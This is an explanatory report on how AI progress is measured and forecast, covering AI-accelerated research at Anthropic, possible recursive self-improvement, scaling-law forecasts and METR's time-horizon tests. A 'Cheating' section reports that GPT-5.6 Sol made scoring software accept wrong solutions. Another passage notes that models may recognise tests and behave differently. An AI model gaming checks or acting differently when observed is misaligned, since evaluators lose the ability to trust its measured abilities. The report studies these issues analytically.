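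Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of the code. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, or programs that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, the true gain is smaller than he estimates. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, the company's overall progress could have sped up by less than a factor of two, because his estimate is for individual researchers.

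The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, but it doesn't show that AI can do the research alone. METR was told that most of the benefit comes from AI assisting people, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

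### Whether progress has begun to feed itself

Yudkowsky would expect AI to cause an acceleration near the point where its improvements to itself start to multiply. Christiano would also expect AI to cause an acceleration, as part of a gradual takeoff. They differ on what happens after the pace has doubled once.

Suppose a company needed 12 months of progress to double its pace, and that its pace stayed constant between doublings. The time to each further doubling would depend on how much more progress that doubling takes.

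| Progress needed for each further doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same each time | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| Twice as much each time | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Four times as much each time | 12 months | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

In the first row, all further doublings would fit into the second year, a runaway process until something else limited it. In the second row, the pace doubles every year, and in the third, the acceleration fades. The dividing line is at twice as much, with each doubling taking less time than the last below it and more time above it. This is a critical threshold like the one in the chain-reaction comparison. METR's result doesn't show which side of it Anthropic is on, because the company has doubled its pace only about once.

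Zvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That would require AI's contribution to keep growing quickly, as in the first row, with no limiting shortage of compute, data or ideas. METR saw no evidence of an important bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so this crucial point is among the hardest for outsiders to judge.

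There is some evidence on the other side. In his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam read OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat, even though benchmark scores rose. If models improve at well-specified problems but not at the messier work of research, AI will speed up its own progress less than benchmarks imply. Astra's score on the ECI also shows no sign of runaway growth, though it doesn't reflect what companies have kept private. If METR's estimate is correct, AI is speeding up progress much more than Greenblatt had expected for 2026, which was only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

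Anthropic has a separate threshold of two years of progress in one, which Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has crossed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

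In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The measurements aren't precise enough to settle whether Anthropic has doubled its pace, since METR's interval runs from well below a factor of two to well above it. A company that wanted to act before reaching the threshold would have to do so while the evidence was still ambiguous.

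### Whether the trend depends on the scale

Height and weight have natural units, but general capability doesn't, so it's hard to say what it means for AI to improve steadily or twice as fast. Suppose a company's best score goes from 100 to 114 in one year, to 128 in the next and to 155 in the third, nearly doubling its pace. Someone who thinks points above 128 represent only half as much progress could relabel 155 as 141.5 without changing how any models rank. The third year's gain would then be about the same as in each earlier year.

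Epoch's spacing of models depends on an assumption about how capability translates into benchmark scores. Its statistical model gives a system with capability C an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If the benchmarks behave this way, the scores determine each model's place on the scale once the zero and the size of a point are chosen. A different curve could fit many of the same scores and space the models differently.

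The meaning of a point may also change over time. The tests change as old benchmarks become saturated, and developers may train more intensively for the kinds of task in the new ones. Scores could then rise faster without a matching gain in other abilities. In METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

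The objection weakens the claim that progress was smooth from 2024 to 2026, since another scale could make the same record look like a series of jumps. It also weakens the claim that Anthropic doubled its pace. Measuring progress in years doesn't avoid the problem, because "two years of progress in one" still assumes that a point gained in 2026 is worth as much as one gained in 2024.

Physical units help only partly. METR's time horizon is measured in hours, and five ECI points once corresponded to about one doubling of it. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year would multiply the horizon about sevenfold each year, so a one-hour horizon would grow by six hours in the first year and by 42 in the second. But a model that can do a 49-hour task isn't necessarily seven times as capable as one that can do a seven-hour task.

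Some questions about jumps, such as how long a rival takes to match a new model, don't depend on how an index spaces its points. GPT-5.5 Pro came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it scored within the margin of error of Fable 5 on Epoch's index. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, another company had matched its general ability in those 16 days.

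## Why abilities are hard to forecast before a model is trained

Before training a large model, developers can predict its loss and some of its test scores. Results from smaller models are little help in predicting its other scores, and developers have no method for predicting abilities that nobody has written a test for.

### What developers can predict

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known successful forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models, trained with 1,000 times less compute, and used it to forecast GPT-4's average results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. However, OpenAI noted that results on individual problems could get worse as models grew, even while the average improved smoothly.

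Even forecasts of loss can go wrong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of training text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate, which meant developers had been training their models on too little text. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues attribute much of the unreliability of small experiments to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each step changes the parameters. They saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, but with 256 combinations, models of 4 to 34 million parameters were enough to find an accurate one.

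Small errors in a fitted trend still grow as the trend is extrapolated further. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as compute to the power −0.15, but a researcher estimates −0.14. Her forecast of that loss will be 2% too high for a model with ten times the compute, and 7% too high for one with 1,000 times.

Du and colleagues found that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they reach the same loss. Lourie and colleagues point out that this holds even for abilities that are hard to know in advance. A developer can therefore use a loss forecast to predict that a cheaper design will match an existing model, but not to predict what a much better model will be able to do.

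Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tried to predict test scores directly from compute. Their formula is −log Q = A/Cᵅ, where Q is the share of correct answers, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. If a tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q and a model scores 4%, models with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times its compute would score 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%. On 12 benchmarks, the formula predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used to fit it, with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

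That is a good result, but two choices made it easier to get. Krajewski and colleagues left out models that scored less than five points above chance, so the method can't be used for an ability that no model has begun to show. They also assumed in their main analysis that scores would reach 100% with unlimited compute, so that analysis couldn't detect a lower limit.

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accounts for the text in the prompt as well as training compute, and reports good predictions for models spanning a thousandfold range of compute.

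### How wrong answers spoil a forecast

Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2023 paper on emergent abilities as a mirage, later tried to find out where predictability disappears between the loss and the test score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The software that marks such a test works in three steps:

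1. It records the probability that the model gives to each option as the next piece of text.
2. It ignores everything else the model might have written, and rescales the options' probabilities to add up to 100%.
3. It counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

The loss on the right answer depends only on that answer's probability, which rises fairly regularly with compute. The mark depends on the wrong answers too. In this invented example, three models of increasing size take the same four-option question:

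| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| Most tempting wrong answer | 4% | 30% | 30% |
| Other two wrong answers together | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Any other text | 78% | 40% | 15% |
| Right answer's share of the four options | 45% | 33% | 53% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong | Right |

The probability of the right answer rises every time, so the loss on it falls steadily. But the medium model gives one wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, so it is marked wrong. Someone who knew only the top row could not have predicted the bottom row.

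Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect of each step on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability correlated above 0.75 with training compute. After the second step, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the third step weakened the relationship further. Switching to the Brier score, which had removed apparent jumps in Schaeffer's 2023 work, didn't restore the relationship, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

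Schaeffer and colleagues explain that these shifts don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the score on that question changes only if one of them overtakes the right answer or falls behind it, so the effects don't offset each other as random measurement errors would. An accurate forecast would have to predict the probability of every wrong answer to every question. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, which gives some hope of a formula relating them. But for the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several powers of ten.

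This explains why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, but it doesn't apply directly to writing programs or proofs, where there is no short list of wrong answers.

### How often single tasks follow a formula

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) sorts 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues according to how scores changed as the loss fell. Scores improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, varied too much to show a clear line, or had no trend.

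Results on the same task could also differ between research groups. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean line in another group's, which used more answer options and differed in other details. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On one task, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured the loss on ordinary web text, but later when they measured it on computer code.

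The two studies measured different things, so 39% and Apple's average error of two points don't necessarily conflict. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in much the same way, used popular benchmarks and dropped the results closest to chance. Lourie and colleagues used a wider range of tasks as they were, and some of the failed forecasts may be due more to the experiments than to the tasks. One of their tests showed no trend simply because the models were too similar in loss. Neither figure measures how well forecasts work in general. Forecasts seem to work best when the developer keeps the method fixed and smaller models already have some success.

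### Predicting a first success

When small models all fail at a task, their scores show no trend that a forecaster could extend to larger models. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) cites results in which models with 300 million to 3 billion parameters all did no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K. A developer who tested only these models couldn't tell which tasks the next model would master.

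*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) describes a way to forecast when models will begin to succeed at a task by fine-tuning models that still fail at it. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher loss than an ordinary one, and therefore earlier in its development. Using more examples makes this happen earlier still. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned many saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, using different numbers of examples. They fitted a curve to the losses at which the models began to beat chance, then extended it down to the few examples that fit in a prompt to predict when a model will succeed without fine-tuning.

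The researchers checked their forecasts on four tasks against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and all four were close. They then asked how early they could have made the forecasts.

| Task | Compute needed for first success, relative to the models used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
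| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples each year, a forecast based on models trained with a quarter of the compute gives a year's warning, and one based on models trained with half gives six months. The GPT-4 report made a forecast from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, which would give about five years' warning, but those smaller models already had the ability being forecast.

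Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost never solved the hard programming problems in the APPS benchmark. Snell and colleagues also estimated that the same kind of model would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer method, which runs a model over a solution already written by an expert or a stronger AI, so the model doesn't have to solve the problem itself. At each token, the researchers record how well the model predicted it, and they can give more weight to rare words or to places where the model was uncertain. A model that can't yet find a solution may still give a high probability to the crucial steps when it reaches them. The method forecast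 scores later in training, over an 18-fold range of compute, with roughly half the error of forecasts from loss or compute. It needs an existing solution, so it can't be used on the open Erdős problems.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, instead of using a formula, to forecast the scores of larger ones. The network uses data from the first 20% of a training run to predict the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the true future loss. These errors are less impressive given the small range of the scores. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from past runs would give an error of only 3.9 points, compared with the network's 2.0. The method also needs data from the first fifth of a training run, so it can't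 help a developer decide whether to start that run.

### Why an early rise doesn't show the ceiling

Suppose a forecaster has scores for three models and wants to know how high later ones will go. Two possible curves are

A = 100/(1 + e^(5−x)) and B = 30/(1 + e^(3.75−x)),

where x goes up by one each time compute grows by some fixed factor. Curve A levels off at 100% and curve B at 30%.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
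|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| Curve B | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 10% | 17% | 27% |

At x = 2, the curves are 0.3 points apart. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone typically moves a score at that level by about 0.9 points. The forecaster would need around 20,000 questions for the gap to be twice the typical error, and she would still have to know that one of these two exact curves was right.

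Both curves start out almost exponential, with A close to 0.67eˣ and B close to 0.71eˣ. The curves clearly differ by x = 4, but by then the models on curve B are more than halfway to their limit.

A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100%, as Krajewski and colleagues did, would predict 73% at x = 6 when the truth might be 27%. Someone who assumed that this kind of model had little room left to improve could predict too low a score from the same three scores.

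### New methods, missing tests and combined skills

All of these forecasts assume that developers will train the next model much like the last one. Reasoning models broke that assumption in 2024, when o1 scored well above the trend for ordinary models on Epoch's index. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford recalls that when OpenAI demonstrated its next reasoning model, o3, that December, the results were "well beyond what was anticipated at the time". He adds that the released version was underwhelming by comparison, so people who raised their expectations after the demonstration may have raised them too far.

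A new training method can also make an old measure less useful. When Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the models' results on hard tests. The correlation was 0.81 when they used measures taken from expert solutions. Loss on web text misses much of what these models learn from practice problems. Hu and colleagues found that standard formulas made errors about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. The unfamiliar families differed in size, training text or design.

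Forecasters also need to know what to forecast. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay on METR's time horizon, gives the example of someone in 2013 with a chart of speech-recognition scores. That person might have predicted the scores for 2015, but could not have used the chart to foresee that computers would start to improve quickly at reading comprehension after 2016. The essay adds that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of much later AI systems, because the benchmarks hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet.

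Skills can combine into far too many possible abilities to test. A hundred skills can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. This is why Snell and colleagues suspect that their method will work less well for AI agents. Fine-tuning can bring out one narrow ability early, but it may not teach a small model to combine many abilities. Their only test of this is the forecast for programming problems, which is encouraging but unverified.

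### How forecasters have done

People can forecast abilities using what they know about developers' plans as well as formulas, and several groups have asked them for numerical estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on MMLU and on two other benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of reading comprehension. Their median forecasts were also low for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, and the institute thought recent results showed that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Individual forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems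 by 2030.

In a survey from April and May 2026, the panel of experts and superforecasters expected faster AI progress and more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Ryan Greenblatt made the opposite mistake in 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written that August, he says he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year. Developers were greatly expanding the training of models on practice problems and had begun several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. He had thought the time horizon might reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

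Progress was still quick. The horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, although Greenblatt thought a single step at o3 might explain the difference. But the large increases in training had not produced a very large jump. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and he expected the horizon to double roughly every 170 days over the next two years.

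That forecast soon turned out to be too low. Starting from GPT-5's score, it works out to about six hours for April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR put an early version of that model at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks could reliably measure. Within a year, a well-informed forecaster had first overestimated the chance of a jump and then underestimated progress.

These cases are too few to measure a general bias, and people remember striking errors better than ordinary successes. Greenblatt's case is still instructive because he had the cause right. He correctly expected developers to expand that kind of training, but he couldn't tell from this how much the models would improve.

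### Whether broad trends are easier to forecast

Overall progress has been easier to predict than particular abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored less than two points above a trend line that Epoch had fitted to its index before the model's release. Gadre and colleagues found that average results across dozens of benchmarks followed a clearer trend than results on single tasks. Lourie and colleagues analyzed the same experiments and found that most tasks didn't scale predictably.

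Average scores are easier to forecast than individual ones because unrelated errors partly cancel. Suppose a forecaster predicts scores on 41 benchmarks, the number in Epoch's index, and is typically off by 10 points on each. If the errors are independent, her average will typically be off by about 1.6 points. But if a new training method unexpectedly raises every score by 10 points, the errors don't cancel and her average is off by the full 10. The broad trend is therefore a good guide except when a jump affects many abilities at once. Greenblatt's two misses were also on a broad measure.

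A trend can also cover fewer kinds of tasks than it appears to. Second Thoughts warns that the tasks behind METR's time horizon are unusually tidy. METR rated the messiness of many of them from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extending the trend to that kind of work means assuming that AI improves at it equally fast.

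A forecast of average performance may be enough for a company deciding how many chips to buy. It is much less useful to a government worried about one dangerous ability, because nothing in Epoch's trend line indicated that Astra would solve two Erdős problems that GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

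## Why tests do not show the limits of a finished model

Researchers can test a finished model instead of forecasting what it can do. If the model succeeds at a task, it has the ability. A failure may mean that it lacks the ability, but the question may also have been faulty, the harness unsuitable or the budget too small.

Failures used to be easier to interpret. Karnofsky (2025) points out in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that until about ten years ago, anyone could name simple things that people could do and AI couldn't, such as recognising an object in a picture or transcribing speech. He argues that AI no longer has such stable limits, and that many prominent claims about what it can't do have quickly proved false.

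### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails a task in all 20 attempts. If its true success rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)²⁰, which is about 5% when p is 14%. Statisticians usually reject a value at the 5% point, so even after 20 failures, the model might still be able to do the task about one time in seven.

| Failures in a row | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
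|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate still plausible | 95% | 45% | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |

In Epoch's first run on the Erdős problems, GPT-5.6 Sol had one attempt at each, so its failure on any particular problem is consistent with almost any success rate on that problem. Its 68 failures together indicate that its average success rate on these problems, under those conditions, was below about 4%.

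A run of successes can also mislead. If a model succeeds five times out of five, the tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is above about 55%, because a model with a 55% success rate would pass all five trials about 5% of the time. Five successes show that the model can do the task, but they are too few to show that it is reliable.

Rare abilities are the easiest to miss. If a model succeeds at a task once in 200 tries on average, a tester who makes 20 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. But if 1,000 users each try it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰).

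These calculations assume that the attempts differ only by luck. If the harness lacks a tool the model needs, every attempt will fail for the same reason. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which makes the true abilities of the most powerful models harder to measure, according to The Indian Express.

### When the tests become too easy

Around 6.5% of the questions in the exam benchmark MMLU contain errors, so the highest score a model can realistically get is about 93%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so the differences between them could be chance. FrontierMath also contained errors before Epoch corrected it.

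METR's time horizon measure has no maximum score, but its estimates become imprecise when the tasks are too easy for a model. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

A simplified example shows why five tasks aren't enough. Suppose a model tries five 16-hour tasks once each, and β in METR's formula is 1:

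| True horizon | Chance of solving each task | Chance of solving exactly three | Chance of solving all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 33% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 31% | 3% |
| 32 hours | 67% | 33% | 13% |
| 64 hours | 80% | 20% | 33% |

If the model solves three of the five tasks, any horizon from 8 to 64 hours could easily explain the result. If it solves all five, longer horizons always fit the result better than shorter ones, so the result sets no upper limit. METR also uses its shorter tasks, but a strong model solves nearly all of those, so they do little to narrow the range.

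The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that with one task more or fewer, an estimate of about 14.5 hours might have been 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks for it.

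Changing the test tasks can change a model's estimated horizon even when the model stays the same. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The subject of the tasks matters as well as their length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero on tasks of two to four hours in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original study. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that this was because there were only six such tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests. AI companies were cautious about training models in cybersecurity in early 2025, so the model may have failed because of the subject. If this suspicion is right, a company could raise its score by training on such contests.

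When tests become too easy, they can also make a model look better than it is. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the fitted horizon was 7.2 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to no upper bound. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks, the horizon fell to between 25 minutes and 1.6 hours in several versions of the exercise. The imaginary results aren't evidence about Astra, but they show how much the first estimate depended on the lack of harder tests.

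The Mythos result excited people on X, one of whom suggested that AI was "taking off", according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that METR's tasks are too easy only if succeeding half the time is enough. With β at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes a four-hour task 80% of the time, but it reaches 95% only on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% on tasks of about ten.

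Marcus is right that METR's existing tasks can still measure improvements in reliability, which matters to a company that wants to leave an AI unsupervised. But reliability is less important for finding the most a model can do, since someone who can recognise a correct result can keep rerunning the model until it produces one.

### Cheating

A success proves an ability only if the model did the intended task. Some models cheat, for example by getting the scoring software to accept a wrong solution. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

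When Sol cheats on a task, the attempt mainly shows that Sol can cheat. METR treats Sol as unable to do the task honestly if it counts the attempt as a failure, and as able to if it counts the attempt as a success. Leaving the attempt out avoids both assumptions but removes evidence about what may be the hardest tasks.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that is a year and a half of progress, so how the tests are scored could hide a large jump or create a false one. METR could narrow the range by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tests, though a capable model might find new loopholes.

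### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can affect a score. Models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles by trial and error, and people can solve all of the puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July.

Astra's 62.7% in September came from a harness that works the same way for every company's models. Its 99.9% came from one that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the text a model can consider at one time. When the record of earlier moves in a long puzzle becomes too long for the context, the software has to select what to keep.

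Changing the software, but not the model, removed nearly all of the shortfall in Astra's first score. Someone who saw only that score might have concluded that more than a third of the benchmark was beyond Astra. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, which makes sense because every model gets the same help. But 99.9% better reflects what Astra can do when someone uses it well.

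It is less clear how much of the second score comes from the model. Marcus thinks much of AI's recent progress comes from tools such as harnesses and programs that check a model's work, rather than from larger models. If so, engineers can keep finding new abilities in an old model by improving the software around it. That supports his view that larger models alone won't be enough, but it also makes the limits of any finished model harder to find.

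Elicitation also includes giving clear instructions. Zvi finds in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's November model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. He considers it highly useful to people who know how to work around this. A tester who writes vague instructions could therefore record a failure on a problem the model can solve.

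### What a bigger budget buys

Most leading models have an effort setting that controls how many tokens they write while working out an answer, which largely determines the cost. Zvi reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led one broad index in late November at its highest setting but tied with its rivals at the next setting down. OpenAI's own charts show its new models reaching top scores similar to Anthropic's at a much lower price. The ranking therefore depends on how much the tester spends.

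More money helps most when software can check the answers, because the tester can buy many attempts and keep any that work. Astra solved three more Erdős problems after Epoch increased the budget and changed the setup. If an attempt costs $5 and succeeds once in 200 tries, spending $100 gives about a 10% chance of a solution, and spending $5,000 gives more than a 99% chance.

But a bigger budget doesn't always help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's proposed "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which an AI and a skilled person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that amount.

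METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours to make the training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve a recent record.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

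GPT-5's failure is better evidence of a limit than most failures, because the model could spend about four times what METR thinks a person would need for a 1% gain. But the evidence comes from one contest, and the volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements. This measure has the advantage of recording the size of an improvement, so a model that makes half as much progress as another still scores higher than one that makes none.

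### METR's new tasks

By late 2026, METR needed longer tasks and a wider range of them. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published new results for public models. According to Newsroom America, they estimated how long people would take on the longer tasks. They also added more open-ended tasks. Estimating the times makes long tasks practical to use, but it introduces some of the guesswork that METR had avoided by timing people.

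Progress on tasks that software can check was still exponential. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. They assessed philosophical arguments less well than people did. When models designed AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being good enough for METR to want to use it.

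Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. People have to grade the work, which takes time, and they may disagree about what counts as good. These tasks make METR's tests more like real research but don't give METR another precise scale.

AI companies also have evidence from the work their staff give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

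Fitting METR's formula to the midpoints of the October ranges gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of roughly a quarter of an hour. Ramez Naam's more careful calculation, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes. He estimates nine minutes for Google. He also estimates that forecasts based on benchmarks imply a horizon 33 times as long as the one he finds at OpenAI.

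Part of this gap is due to differences between the people being compared. METR timed generally skilled programmers, but a specialist who already knows the work might be up to ten times as fast, so a task that takes METR's programmers ten hours could take an OpenAI researcher one hour. That would still leave a threefold gap.

The lower figures may not be the models' limits either. Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, and its tools can break. Naam tried to allow for this by raising OpenAI's figure, but nobody can say exactly how many of the failures were due to the model.

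In September, he read OpenAI's results as flat. The company has since revised its method and published a longer record, which shows a clear rise. He now argues that success on real tasks is growing much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predict. That is a reason to doubt those forecasts, but it doesn't show that progress is about to stop.

### Nathan Witkin's criticism of METR

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. His main complaints are about how realistic the tasks are, whether models have seen the answers, and how METR timed people.

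Witkin points out that software scores every task in the original set, that no task involves working with other agents, and that few tasks penalize a single mistake. On the half of the tasks that METR rated messier, no model then available succeeded more than 30% of the time. He thinks this should have been the main result.

METR had listed these differences itself. Its original paper also found that models were improving at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks, which suggests that the trend could be more reliable than the horizons. In an interview that the journalist Derek Thompson quotes, METR's Sydney Von Arx warned people against reading too much into the chart. David Rein, also of METR, told people to take the organisation seriously when it calls its estimates "extremely noisy". The open-ended tasks that METR added in November partly address the complaint.

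Witkin's second complaint is that models may have memorised some of the answers. Most of METR's original tasks came from a collection called HCAST, which groups similar tasks into families. He identified 35 of the 46 families METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. If a model saw a solution in training, it may succeed only because it remembers the answer. It is unclear how much this raised the scores, because a public solution isn't always in a model's training text, and a model may not remember it.

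The third complaint is about how long humans took to do the tasks, since the whole scale depends on those times. METR had 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, mostly by people its staff knew. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks encouraged them to work slowly.

METR also paid bonuses for success and speed, which gave people who expected to be fastest a good reason to hurry. Others could still earn more by taking longer. For example, suppose a programmer earns $100 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average. If he finishes first among the participants, in three hours, he earns $300 in wages and $600 in bonuses. If he takes five hours, he earns $500 in wages and a $200 bonus.

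*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, tests how much errors in these times would matter. It accounts for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty from timing so few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

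This is expected if the errors affect all tasks equally. If every human completion time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, but the number of months between doublings stays the same. But ErnestScribbler warns that the trend itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, and only METR has the data to check this. The analysis also needs checking, since it is a pseudonymous forum post with code written almost entirely by AI.

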